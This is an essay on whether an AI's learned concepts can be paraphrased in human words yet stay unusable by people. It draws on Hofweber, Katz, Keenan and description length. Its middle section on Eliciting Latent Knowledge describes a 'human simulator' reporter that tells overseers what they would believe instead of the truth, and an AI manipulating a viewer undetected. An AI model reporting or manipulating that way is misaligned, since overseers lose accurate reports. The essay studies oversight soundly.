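# Machine concepts that can be put into human words but not used by people: description length and cognitive limits

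## Two ways a machine's concept can be out of reach

Machine-learning systems learn their own ways of categorizing things, and their training doesn't guarantee that these match people's. If a system uses a distinction that people don't have, anyone who must check its work will want it explained in human words. That explanation can fail in two different ways.

Honeybees illustrate the first way. The philosopher Thomas Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, points out that a honeybee can represent where the nectar is, but could never represent that there is an economic crisis in Greece. More time or a better teacher would not help, because the bee has the wrong kind of mind. Perhaps some possible machine could have concepts that people are likewise unable to represent.

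For the second, imagine a bank whose fraud detector flags card payments by a rule it has learned. An engineer extracts the rule and prints it in English. Each clause is simple, such as "the amount is over forty euros", "the customer has never used this shop" or "less than nine minutes have passed since the last payment". But the rule has six million clauses, with exceptions nested inside exceptions. The printout doesn't help a clerk who has two minutes to decide about a flagged payment, even though it states the whole rule in words she knows.

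A *concept* is a way of sorting cases that a person or machine uses in thinking, predicting or acting. This deliberately broad definition covers "dog" and "overdue invoice", as well as whatever internal distinction makes a neural network treat two sentences differently, whether or not the network understands anything. A *vocabulary* is the stock of words that speakers already have. A *compositional paraphrase* describes a concept using only that stock and the ordinary rules of grammar and logic. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) mention in *Xeno-Interpretability* that Russian has separate words for lighter blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*), where English has only "blue". An English speaker can still use the two-word compositional paraphrase "light blue", which is good enough for most purposes, so lacking a word is a much smaller problem than lacking a concept.

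*Oversight* means judging what an AI system does or reports. The *overseer* may be one person or several people with tools.

### Ineffable in principle and ineffable in practice

Hofweber asks whether there are truths that humans cannot represent at all, in thought or in language. The answer depends largely on what "cannot" means. His example is the "sand-metric" of the earth, the precise distance between each pair of grains of sand on the planet. He estimates that there are about 10²⁴ grains, which makes roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. Anyone can state the distance between two given grains, and the whole truth is just these statements joined by "and", but it is too long for anyone ever to say or think.

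A speaker could shorten the description by listing only three coordinates for each grain, rounded to an agreed precision, since the distances can be calculated from them. That leaves about 3 × 10²⁴ numbers. Reading them out at one per second would still take around 10¹⁷ years, several million times the age of the universe.

Hofweber calls a truth like this *de facto ineffable*, meaning that only limited time and memory keep people from thinking or saying it. A truth is *completely ineffable* if people could not think or say it "even with unlimited resources like time and memory". He tests for this stronger kind by imagining a creature that grasps the truth and has also mastered our language. If the creature could not get the truth across to us, however hard it tried and whatever help it gave, the truth is completely ineffable. The sand-metric is not, because an immortal listener with a perfect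 memory could take in its full description.

Hofweber's distinction concerns truths, but with some adjustment it also applies to concepts. An *inexpressible concept* is one that no human description could convey, even with unlimited time and memory. It corresponds to his complete ineffability. An *unusable description* is a correct description that people cannot hold in mind, get through or apply in the time they have. The sand-metric is the extreme case, but the category is much wider than Hofweber's de facto ineffable. A four-page rule can be stated, so it is not ineffable in either of his senses, but it is useless to someone who has ten seconds to apply it. Whether a description is usable depends on who is using it and how long they have.

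Hofweber's "ineffable" also differs from "inexpressible" as defined above in how it treats names. Hofweber considers a property that people cannot pick out for themselves, and supposes that helpful aliens give us their word for it, "wallereanesfsa". He suggests that we could then perhaps represent the fact that something is wallereanesfsa, even if we had no understanding of what we were representing. By that standard the property might not be ineffable. But the word alone would not make it expressible in the sense used here, because it would not tell an overseer which things are wallereanesfsa and so would not convey the concept.

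Hofweber notes that he could photograph something ineffable and so represent it in a way, but his question is about *conceptual* representation, the kind found in thought and language. A colour map of the activity inside a neural network isn't a conceptual representation either. He also distinguishes ineffability from ignorance. Nobody can find out whether the number of grains of sand on earth was odd or even on 18 February 1923, but both possibilities are easy to state.

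Hofweber sets the de facto ineffable aside because he is asking whether metaphysics can hope to describe all of reality, and a shortage of time doesn't affect that question. (He gives several arguments that completely ineffable truths exist, and later questions an assumption they all depend on.) An overseer can't set the de facto ineffable aside so easily, because a shortage of time may be the only thing putting a machine's concept out of reach.

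### Where the question comes up in AI

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, run into the problem whenever they find an internal pattern and try to say what it stands for. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model's internal representations need not match familiar human concepts or break down easily into them. A representation that is very hard to break down into familiar concepts has a long paraphrase, and one that can't be broken down at all may have none.

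Pierucci and colleagues make the bolder suggestion that a language model may use distinctions for which "no adequate concept exists within the human conceptual repertoire". They call these *xeno-representations*, and they usefully separate locating a representation from saying what it means. Experimenters might know exactly where in the network a pattern occurs, measure when it is active, and record how the model's behaviour changes when they switch it on and off. They might still be unable to say what the pattern distinguishes, in which case they would have, in Hofweber's terms, a name for it but no understanding of it.

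They also contrast their proposal with a milder kind of strangeness, found in scientific ideas that people were unlikely to come up with but can follow once somebody presents them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a short essay on a University of Chicago site, gives an example close to this milder kind, in which a present-day physicist arrives in the year 500 with a bag of electronics and has to explain how they work. The explanation would take years of teaching and a lot of new words, but we know that people can learn the physics, because some have. According to the essay, machines' concepts will probably differ from ours mostly when they are theoretical or devised for special tasks, and much less when they are about things like tables and dogs.

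The phrase "no adequate concept" is ambiguous because "adequate" is undefined. If a six-million-clause description is adequate, many strange representations might be expressible in human terms. If it isn't, the fraud detector's rule already counts as alien, even though it is written in plain English. Finding that a concept can't be put into human words is different from finding that its description is too long for people to use, and the two findings call for different responses from anyone supervising the machine.

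### The guarded diamond

The best-known treatment of the gap between a machine's concepts and an overseer's is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and actuators protect a diamond from thieves. The AI that operates it is built around a learned *predictor*, which takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera will show if the system carries them out. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking ones. People don't need to understand the actions, and many of the sequences would be far too complicated for them to follow.

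Some sequences produce a video that looks good even though something bad has happened. Suppose a thief puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and walks off with the real one. The predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal, but the predictor must have taken account of the screen somewhere in its computation, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. This is the *latent knowledge* of the title, information that the model uses and the overseer does not see. Christiano and colleagues admit they have no formal definition of "knows", and they work with examples that leave little room for argument.

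They propose adding a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it stays accurate in cases where they aren't sure.

To examine that hope, the report treats both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a *Bayes net*, a set of variables linked by probabilities, so that observing some gives evidence about the rest. The two nets can contain different variables. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

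One possible reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*, goes through all those points, finds the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. Another, the *human simulator*, uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. With the thief's screen in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is on the pedestal. In the easy training cases they give the same answers, which is why training may fail to select the honest one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses this contrast to explain the problem.

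When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The AI might reason about atoms where people reason about solid objects. It might also work at a higher level than people do, forecasting the long-term future from principles about memes and sociology without ever referring to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, where the AI predicts in ways that people might not recognise as abstractions at all. In a footnote they guess that such an AI might, for instance, mix rules about how to think with beliefs about the world, or reason directly from a mass of correlations that has no hierarchy.

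### Does anyone have to explain the AI's concepts?

The 2021 report mostly avoids requiring people to understand the AI's concepts. Its direct translator carries information from those concepts into ones the person already has, and the person reads only the answer, not the translation rule. If a rule refers to trillions of variables, no person could use it as a description, but a computer can still run it. The report assumes that such a rule exists for each human variable, but it says it cannot specify what these rules should do in general, or even why we should expect them to exist.

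They also restrict elicitation to questions that already mean something to the person and have an unambiguous answer. This *narrow* elicitation, as they call it, leaves out "explaining novel concepts". They accept that important things may be happening that people have no way to ask about, and would be content for the AI to attribute these to chance.

In one of their examples, the overseers think that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model of the world contains viruses. The AI does not have to teach them about germs. If ten guests fall ill after a party, it should answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that the overseers use the word to describe, but it should not give that answer if someone poisoned the guests. The authors concede that the boundaries are fuzzy and would not fault an AI for its answers in unclear cases.

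Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. If people can find out whether they are really alive and well, they can leave the hard concepts to their wiser future selves. Gerlach's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a forum notice for a talk by Christiano, includes an abstract with the same restriction. In it, Christiano claims that eliciting knowledge only where there is little doubt how to describe it to a human would do much of what is needed. But narrow elicitation misses some real dangers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement chosen so skilfully that five years later the viewer devotes himself to making paperclips. Nothing in the process looks wrong to him at any point, so he would not know what to ask. They hope to deal with such manipulation by other means.

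So the 2021 report sets inexpressible concepts aside without denying that there are any. Its position on length is less settled. It says it is possible that some of the thinking in large language models happens "in ways that are quite alien and that may not have short explanations". This worry would be justified even if the thinking could be explained, as long as the explanation was long. The report considers using a machine to search for the changes to a person's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. A footnote adds that the person would need AI assistants, because a proposed change might be too large to process in a reasonable time.

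The improved picture might also contain nothing that obviously corresponds to "diamond". The paper compares this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, and suggests that people might need a few years to find themselves in it. Its goal is a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any such model. According to the paper, there will probably not be time to run the procedure, but it would be enough to know that a team could run it given enough time. This is a reasonable standard for theory, and Hofweber makes the same allowance, but the clerk at the bank does not have that extra time.

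*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later made the idealisation more explicit in a formal restatement of the problem. It assumes that every variable in the environment has a unique name that questions can use to refer to it, and that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world. The first assumption rules out variables that nobody can ask about, and the second rules out an overseer who has all the data but cannot work through it. Yet the person in one of the paper's own illustrations looks a lot like such an overseer. A drone sends her its camera feed and its LiDAR readings, which are distances measured with laser pulses. She receives every data point that the drone has but can make nothing of the LiDAR. She knows what "size" and "distance" mean, so her problem is not a missing concept.

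This leaves two questions. Is a correct compositional paraphrase of a machine's concept, however long, enough to make the concept translatable into human language, or must people also be able to use the translation? And when oversight of an AI system fails, is it because people lack a concept or because they cannot get through a description in time?

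## Does every concept have a paraphrase in human words?

Asking whether a very long paraphrase is good enough only makes sense if a paraphrase always exists. Philosophers and linguists were arguing about a closely related question long before anyone had neural networks to oversee. They asked whether every thought can be put into words, and whether people can say in any language whatever they can say in another.

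### The case for yes

Jerrold Katz, an American philosopher of language, gave the fullest defence of the optimistic answer in the 1970s. His *principle of effability* holds that every proposition is the meaning of some sentence in every natural language. A proposition is what "snow is white" and its French translation have in common. Katz counted any thought that someone could in principle have as a proposition, so if the principle is true, all human languages can express the same things, including every possible thought. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, traces the debate that followed and finds that Katz gave surprisingly little direct argument for the principle.

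The principle is appealing largely because of how sentences are built. A language has a finite number of words and rules for combining them, but speakers can apply the rules to their own results ("the owner of the shop", "the brother of the owner of the shop"), so there is no limit to the length or number of sentences. The logician Gottlob Frege found it astonishing that a few syllables could express a thought that nobody had had before, and his explanation was that the parts of a sentence correspond to the parts of the thought.

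A language can have infinitely many sentences and still be unable to express most things. Katz recognized this. He cited evidence that honeybees can produce endless new dances, all about where to find food. He also imagined a signing ape that repeats the word "apple" once for each apple it wants, which gives it infinitely many sentences, all about apples.

So the argument from composition also needs the premise that the basic vocabulary covers all the ingredients of thought. Katz modelled his version on the study of speech sounds, where linguists describe every sound by a short list of features, such as whether it is nasal. He similarly analysed the verb "chase" into features for activity, physical movement, speed, following something, and the purpose of catching it. He thought that people are born with a stock of such features, and that every proposition can be represented by some combination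 of them. He admitted that he had only a sketch of an explanation for why the stock should be complete. A machine that learned its distinctions from millions of card payments didn't start with the human stock, so the missing premise matters even more in its case.

The linguist Roman Jakobson reported that speakers of Chukchee, a language of north-eastern Siberia, called a screw a "rotating nail", steel "hard iron" and chalk "writing soap". These compositional paraphrases are good evidence that a missing word is usually no great obstacle. They are weaker evidence about cases where the component concepts are missing too, since the Chukchee already had nails, iron and soap.

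John Searle's *principle of expressibility*, "whatever can be meant can be said", sounds like the same claim, but he argued for it with cases where people say less than they mean. For example, someone who answers "Yes" when asked if she is going to the cinema could have said "Yes, I am going to the cinema". Enos points out that this shows only that speakers can fill in what they left out, not that they can say something their language lacks the resources to discuss.

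It may be impossible to finish filling in what a sentence leaves unsaid. Searle later thought that understanding any sentence depends on many assumptions that nobody ever makes fully explicit, which he called the Background. A customer who orders a veggie burger does not want it encased in concrete or weighing a hundred pounds, but probably no finite order could rule out every such mishap. In *Can We Say What We Mean?*, Navarro-Reyes uses the Background to criticise Searle's earlier principle. *You can say what you think* takes a milder view, arguing that people can generally put their thoughts into words even if no sentence ever fully captures a proposition.

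The Background is a bigger problem for ordinary speech than for a machine's rule. A computer has no common sense, so its program has to cover every case explicitly. The problem returns when an engineer translates the program into everyday terms like "a shop the customer has never used", because somebody then has to decide whether a new branch of a familiar shop counts.

### Setting length and memory aside

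Katz also appealed to experience. He claimed that speakers almost always find a sentence for what they want to say, and that when they can't, everyone blames the speaker and not the language. The linguist Edward Keenan, his most persistent critic, reminded readers of all the papers they had started and never finished, and asked how anyone could tell whether the writer or the language was at fault.

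Katz could be so confident because he separated what a language contains from what its speakers manage to do with it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge despite limited memory, fatigue and distraction. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical English. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, and the mouse escaped. Most people can't follow the sentence when they hear it, and nobody could with two or three more animals added. On Chomsky's view, the difficulty comes from limited memory, and even the longer versions are grammatical.

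Katz treated expression the same way. He stated a separate principle about speakers, that they can express every thought in some utterance, and said it would hold for an idealised speaker in ideal conditions. Real speakers cannot express some thoughts because those thoughts are too long or too complex for them, but he did not count this against effability, which is a principle about languages. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, a blog post defending Katz, likewise notes that his hypothesis does not claim that every language can express a proposition in the same number of words.

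A linguist can reasonably ignore limits on memory and time. A theory of English grammar would be worse if it had to set a maximum sentence length, and the maximum would differ between listeners anyway. But the difficulty for the clerk with two minutes to decide about a flagged payment is entirely one of performance, and a theory that assumes unlimited memory and time leaves out the limits that are stopping her.

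Katz also thought that creatures with better minds than ours could use English or French to express propositions that humans cannot grasp. So even if effability is true and every concept can be put into a sentence, an AI could state its concept exactly, in a grammatical English sentence made of familiar words, without any human reader understanding it.

The idealisation is still useful for diagnosing why an overseer can't understand a concept. If a paraphrase exists for an ideal speaker, more time, better notes or a colleague might help the overseer use it. If none exists, these won't help, and she should stop asking the machine for an explanation in words.

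### Keenan's objection to exact translation

Keenan's main objection was that languages have to be efficient enough to talk in, which makes them less precise. For example, "John told Bill that he was sick" leaves open which of the two was sick. No known language marks its pronouns thoroughly enough to always prevent this, because listeners can usually work out the meaning and the extra marking would be a burden. Keenan therefore proposed a weaker principle: "Anything that can be thought can be expressed with enough precision for efficient communication."

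Keenan expected exact translation to fail sometimes, because different languages leave different things vague or unsaid. Most of his examples concern the difference between asserting something and taking it for granted. Someone who says "The killers disposed of John's corpse" takes it for granted that John is dead. According to Keenan, speakers of some languages can take for granted information that speakers of others have to state. Some Hebrew relative clauses, for example, seem to have no English equivalent with the same properties, so an English speaker has to convey their content in some other way. Katz replied that exact translations did exist in such cases, though they might be very unnatural.

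Enos agrees with the critics about at least some of the examples, which is enough to refute Katz's claim about exact translation. But it's hard to see these examples as evidence of unreachable concepts, because Keenan conceded that they had translations good enough for practical communication. A clerk who needs to know whether the customer has used a shop before can learn this from a printout that either asserts it or presupposes it.

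Keenan also conceded that nobody can prove that a sentence has no translation, because there are infinitely many candidates and a better translator might always find one. Researchers who try to describe what a pattern inside a network stands for have the same problem. If they fail, the pattern may be indescribable, or they may not have found the right description yet. Keenan's remedy was to look for systematic gaps between languages, which are harder to attribute to bad luck.

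Katz and Keenan disagreed about what new words show. Katz imagined a Pacific islander who studies physics in America and goes home to teach it in his own language. The islander would have to borrow or invent many words, but Katz thought the language's grammar and existing meanings would accommodate them, and that it would still be the same language. Keenan agreed that a language keeps its identity when it gains words. If English speakers coined "smush" for snow that has partly melted and frozen again, they would still be speaking English. But he thought that allowing such additions made the claim trivial, because it would then mean only that people can keep adding words to languages until they all have the same expressive power. Enos adds that Katz comes close to assuming his conclusion, because he still had to show that the island language could support the new physics.

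Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, distinguishes two ways of extending a language. A *weak extension* introduces a new term using only the existing language, as when mathematicians define "continuous" in terms of "limit". A *strong extension* needs something outside language, such as pointing at a sample. "Smush" is a weak extension, since its definition is a paraphrase that English speakers could have used all along. A term introduced by a strong extension may have had no paraphrase beforehand. Pruss thinks that people can have some thoughts they can express only by extending their language in the strong way.

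### Hofweber's arguments for ineffable truths

Keenan's cases are about differences between human languages. Hofweber considers all human languages together and gives four arguments that some truths are completely ineffable.

The first argument comes from evolution. Human minds developed to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, some of them food and some dangerous. There is no obvious reason why a mind shaped by those problems should be able to represent everything else, and we already know that very small things behave quite differently. The second argument is that we can imagine beings who could represent facts we can't, just as we can represent facts a honeybee can't. Hofweber's argument doesn't require such beings to exist, because the facts would be there without them.

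The third argument is that there are more facts than sentences. Every sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite stock, so in principle one could list all the sentences, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. This makes the sentences *countable*. The real numbers, which include all the infinite decimals, are not countable, because for any list of infinite decimals we can construct one that is missing from it. Its first digit after the point is 5, unless the first decimal on the list has a 5 there, in which case it is 4. We choose its second digit by the same rule, using the second digit of the second decimal, and so on. The new decimal then differs from every decimal on the list in at least one place. For each real number there is a separate fact, namely that it is a real number, so the facts are not countable either.

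Katz answered that he had claimed only that every proposition can be expressed by a sentence, not that every fact can. Enos finds the result odd because it seems to imply that some plain facts about numbers are unthinkable.

Hofweber's fourth argument is that the facts and what people can represent are different things, so a perfect match between them should have an explanation. One possible explanation is that the world depends on our minds, but this is hard to believe, since there would have been electrons without us. Without a better explanation, he says, we should expect a mismatch.

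These arguments are strong when applied to reality as a whole but much weaker when applied to what a computer does. A program is also a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many programs and the third argument doesn't apply to them. The fourth can be answered too. Human language covers the steps a computer takes because people designed computers and described every operation in words before building them. A person can read a program, unlike the bee faced with an economics textbook. The argument from evolution still applies, but it seems to cast more doubt on whether people can understand a concept than on whether they can describe it. Physicists have described how very small things behave, even though human minds did not evolve for it.

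### Which gaps would survive an alien's help

In Hofweber's incommunicability test, a creature that knows our language tries to tell us a truth, and the result depends on what counts as telling. If we lack only contact with a distant object, the creature can give us its name for the object, and we can then refer to it, much as we refer to Socrates through a long chain of other speakers. Perhaps it can do the same for a property. By the same method, it could name a whole truth "Bob", and we could say "Bob is true". Nothing would then be ineffable, but Hofweber calls this result too shallow. He allows names for ordinary objects and excludes names for facts and propositions.

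He thinks the real danger is missing *structure*. Much of what we say has the form "this object has that property", but "the road is wet because it rained" joins two whole sentences with "because". We happen to have this way of putting a thought together, but there might be others that human minds lack, and naming more things would not supply them.

If there were ineffable truths, we might never notice them, so the fact that we never seem to encounter any is poor evidence that there are none. Hofweber compares our position to that of the whole numbers. Adding, subtracting or multiplying two whole numbers always gives another whole number. Someone who knew only whole numbers and these operations would conclude that there were no other numbers, even though there are infinitely many fractions between each whole number and the next. Our concepts might be closed in a similar way, with causes and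 explanations always leading from things we can represent to other things we can represent.

The comparison is more reassuring about particular questions. If our concepts are closed under causes and explanations, then whenever we can ask why something happened, we can generally state the answer, even if we never discover it. Hofweber's examples are why the sky is blue and who ate his apple. "Why did the detector flag this payment?" looks like the same kind of question.

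### The idealist reply

Hofweber makes the case for ineffable truths but ends up rejecting it. All four arguments rely on the assumption that facts form a domain of things that exist whether or not anyone represents them. He thinks this misreads how we talk about facts. If a child wants a unicorn, it follows that she wants something, but there isn't any unicorn that she wants. The word "something" just generalises over the ways we could complete the sentence. He suggests that the same goes for "Ann said something" and "every truth can be put into words". On this reading, the second sentence is an endless conjunction with a clause for every sentence of our own language (and, in his full version, for every object that the sentence could be about). The clause for each sentence is that we can express what that sentence expresses, which is obviously true.

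This sounds like a trick, and Hofweber compares it with a man who says he owns everything and explains that by "everything" he means all his things. Hofweber replies that the man has restricted the word and that Hofweber himself has not, because on his account there are no further facts for it to leave out. He calls the resulting view *conceptual idealism*. It holds that the range of claims that could be true depends on us, although which of them are true does not. It follows that no aliens could represent facts that we can't, though they might well have better technology. He thinks the issue depends on a largely empirical question about how human languages work, and as far as he can tell the evidence favours idealism.

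Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, also denies that there could be ineffable truths, and argues that the idea of truths with a structure we can't represent is incoherent. But she thinks the people who should deny them are realists, who believe in a world independent of our minds. She leaves room for another kind of ineffable insight, one that doesn't take the form of a truth, and suggests that the explanation of why anything exists may be like this.

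Hofweber, an idealist, holds that an alien inscription has no content if we can't translate it even in principle. Even if he is right, and the same is true of patterns inside a neural network, such a pattern could still determine which payments a bank blocks, and someone would still have to supervise it.

### A paraphrase for anything a computer runs

For concepts that run on a computer, a much quicker argument is that English can already describe any distinction a network makes, however strange, as "whatever makes this network output yes".

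In Pruss's terms, the phrase is a strong extension of the language, because "this network" points at a machine. He uses a similar device for thoughts. If Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" expresses that fact. He concludes that anything humanly ineffable must also be humanly unthinkable. Pruss allows that there could be a fact a thinker can consider only together with certain others, and we might then be unable to single it out for the sentence to express. Pointing at a network could fail in the same way if two distinctions inside it were always active together.

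We can also paraphrase a concept without pointing. Suppose a very small fraud detector multiplies the amount of a payment, in hundreds of euros, by 0.8, adds 1.5 if the shop is new to the customer, and subtracts 0.1 for every minute since the last payment. It flags the payment if the result is more than 1. A payment of 60 euros at a new shop, four minutes after the previous one, scores 0.48 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.58, so the detector flags it. The same payment at a familiar shop scores 0.08 and goes through.

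A large network does far more arithmetic, but English has words for numbers, adding, multiplying and comparing. Someone could therefore describe the whole network in existing words, without any pointing, though the description would be very long. With unlimited time and memory, a person could follow it and sort every case just as the machine does. If that is enough to convey a concept, then every concept that runs on a digital computer can be expressed in words.

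### Naming a concept and grasping it

Both descriptions have the right *reference*, meaning that they pick out the machine's distinction and no other. They also have the right *extension*, the set of cases that the concept applies to. This is enough for some purposes. A bank can write "block every payment that the detector flags" into its procedures, and the instruction is clear. The bank can also count the flagged payments and see how many turn out to be fraudulent.

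The short phrase can't be used to check the detector, though. If the concept is defined as whatever the detector flags, the detector can't be wrong about it. An auditor who asks whether it was right to flag Tuesday's payment can only be told yes, because it flagged the payment. She needs an independent idea of what the detector is supposed to flag. The phrase also changes meaning when engineers retrain the system, unless it specifies a version.

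An auditor who has only the phrase also can't tell whether a new payment is flagged without running the detector. With the written-out arithmetic, she could do the sums herself, but she might do them correctly for years without knowing what the flagged payments have in common.

Suppose they are all cases of thieves testing stolen cards with small purchases before making large ones. Once the auditor knows this, she can infer that a large purchase is probably coming, that the bank should ring the customer, and that a burst of small payments from a Christmas shopper is probably a false alarm. None of these conclusions is in the arithmetic. To *grasp* a concept, as opposed to having a name or a procedure for it, is to be able to recognise new cases and connect it to other things one knows.

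Having the right extension doesn't guarantee these connections. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so "equal-sided triangle" and "equal-angled triangle" have the same extension. But a child who can measure sides and has never heard of angles can sort triangles correctly without understanding the second phrase.

People can sometimes grasp a concept by being shown examples. Children learn "red" from samples and can apply it to new things because they already see red things as alike. A person shown a thousand payments flagged by a network may not see them as alike, and if she doesn't, a thousand more may not help. Someone with unlimited time to work through every case in the written-out version might notice patterns and form her own concepts to fit them, but the argument from arithmetic doesn't show that she would succeed.

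Whether a compositional paraphrase makes a machine's concept translatable depends on what the translation is for. For anything that runs on a digital computer, a paraphrase can always state in human words which cases the concept covers, but that doesn't guarantee that people will understand the concept. Since words can describe any distinction a language model makes, the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues suspect in these models have to be distinctions that nobody could grasp from the description. Showing that a model has any would require showing that people still fail to grasp them after enough time and help.

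## How long a paraphrase becomes

Writing out a network's arithmetic proves that a paraphrase exists, but there may be a much shorter one. The engineer who printed six million clauses might have missed a regularity that would reduce them to a page. We can therefore infer little from the length of a printout about how long a paraphrase has to be.

### The shortest description in a given language

The *description length* of something is the size of its shortest description in a stated language. Mathematicians make this exact by using a programming language. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "01" repeated a million times. The string has two million symbols, but a one-line program prints it. A program that prints a record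 of two million coin tosses usually can't be much shorter than one that contains the whole record. The complexity of a concept is likewise the length of the shortest program that correctly decides whether the concept applies to a given case.

The result depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Take any two languages, U and V, that are both general enough to run every possible program, and write C for complexity. The *invariance theorem* states that there is a fixed number c such that, for every string y,

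C_V(y) ≤ C_U(y) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, written in V, that can run programs written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest U program for y gives a V program that prints y. The number c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every y.

The constant c is the length of a textbook that teaches one language's vocabulary in another. If a machine can describe a concept in ten words of its own, a description for people can consist of an English textbook on the machine's vocabulary followed by those ten words. People need only one textbook, however many concepts they read about.

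Mathematicians usually ignore c because they study longer and longer strings, for which a fixed addition eventually becomes negligible. But c can matter a great deal to someone who wants to understand one concept this year. The theorem puts no upper limit on c, and for a neural network it might be huge. What the network's internal terms do depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a printout of the weights would be one possible textbook. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading day and night at an average speed gets through about 4 billion bits (binary digits) a year. At that rate, reading a model with 100 billion four-bit weights would take a century.

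There might be a much shorter textbook, but no general method can find the shortest one. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. A slightly longer program could then use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But this second program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not be above a million bits.

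### Taking the definitions out

*Unfolding* a description means replacing each defined word with its definition until only the starting vocabulary is left. This can make a short text extremely long.

Suppose a bank analyst defines forty new terms. The first, "blick", means "a transaction that came straight after one refund at the same shop and straight before another refund at that shop", which is 20 words. The second, "dax", has the same definition with "blick" in place of "refund", the third uses "dax" in that place, and so on. The forty definitions total 800 words.

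To unfold "dax", replace both uses of "blick" by the 20 words that define it. The other 18 words stay, so the result has 18 + 2 × 20 = 58 words. If L(k) is the unfolded length of the kth term, then

L(k) = 18 + 2L(k−1), with L(0) = 1

because the starting word, "refund", is a single word. This works out as L(k) = 19 × 2ᵏ − 18. The tenth term has 19,438 words and the fortieth has 20,890,720,927,726, or about 21 trillion.

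But the concept can be described in far fewer than 21 trillion words. A dax is a refund with two more refunds at the same shop, one two transactions earlier and the other two transactions later. The fortieth term applies when every second transaction at the shop, from forty before to forty after, was a refund. One sentence is enough because the unfolded text repeats the same 41 conditions. Even if nobody had spotted the pattern, the analyst's 800-word list would be a complete description in ordinary English, since it explains every new term it uses. Unfolded length is the length of a description written without defining any new terms, and it can be vastly greater than description length.

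Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, tried to build mathematics from a small formal language. They thought their definition of the number 1 would take tens of thousands of symbols to write out in full. Mathias (1999), in *The ineffable name of 1*, puts the length at 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links between them. The full definition would fill more than a million books of a thousand pages each.

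Mathias blames the length on how Bourbaki's language expresses "there is". To state that some x satisfies a condition R, the language forms a name for an object that satisfies R if anything does, and replaces every x in R with that name. The name consists of one extra symbol and a copy of R. In Mathias's example, R has 50 symbols, including two x's and five y's. To write "there is an x such that R", we replace both x's with the 51-symbol name, which gives 50 − 2 + 2 × 51 = 150 symbols. There are now 15 y's, because each copy of R added five. If we then put "there is a y such that" in front, we replace all 15 with a 151-symbol name, which brings the total to 2,400. The opposite order gives 3,900 symbols, although the two statements are trivially equivalent.

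Bourbaki's 1970 edition made one small change by defining the ordered pair, which had previously been a basic symbol. This lengthened the unfolded number 1 to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ symbols. Solovay (1998) computed the lengths before and after this change with a program and reported them in *Results*, a message to Mathias, correcting Mathias's earlier figure of 2 × 10⁷³ for the second.

Mathias also found a definition of 1 in Bourbaki's language that needs only 176 symbols. It describes a set that has a member and whose members are all equal to each other. The trillions of symbols came from Bourbaki's choice of definitions, and children understand the number 1 without them. So an enormous unfolded paraphrase is not evidence that a machine's concept is alien, or even difficult.

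This kind of growth is normal in mathematics. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured it in MathLib, a library of hundreds of thousands of definitions and theorems in the computer language Lean. An item's written length is about the same however many layers of definitions it rests on, but its unfolded length roughly doubles with each layer, as in the bank example. The longest item unfolds to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

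Computers can't work with texts of that length either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that AI agents a billion times faster than people would be no better than we are at handling proofs 10¹⁰⁰ steps long. A machine that uses a concept must store it in a form that fits in its memory. The concept's description is therefore at most as long as the machine's stored program and weights, though this can still be far too long for a person.

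### Saying the same things at different lengths

Computer scientists distinguish between what a language can express and how briefly it can do so. In 1995, Gogic, Kautz, Papadimitriou and Selman compared several formal languages for storing knowledge in this way. Two languages can express the same concepts even though some descriptions are exponentially longer in one than in the other.

For a form with thirty yes/no questions, English can express the concept "an odd number of the answers are yes" in eight words because it has the word "odd". The description becomes far longer if it can only be a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause requires certain answers to certain questions. Every clause has to mention all thirty questions, because changing an omitted answer would turn an odd total into an even one. Each clause therefore covers only one way of filling in the form. There are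 2²⁹ ways to get an odd total, so the list needs 536,870,912 clauses. An engineer who extracted this list from a network might reasonably think the rule hopelessly complicated.

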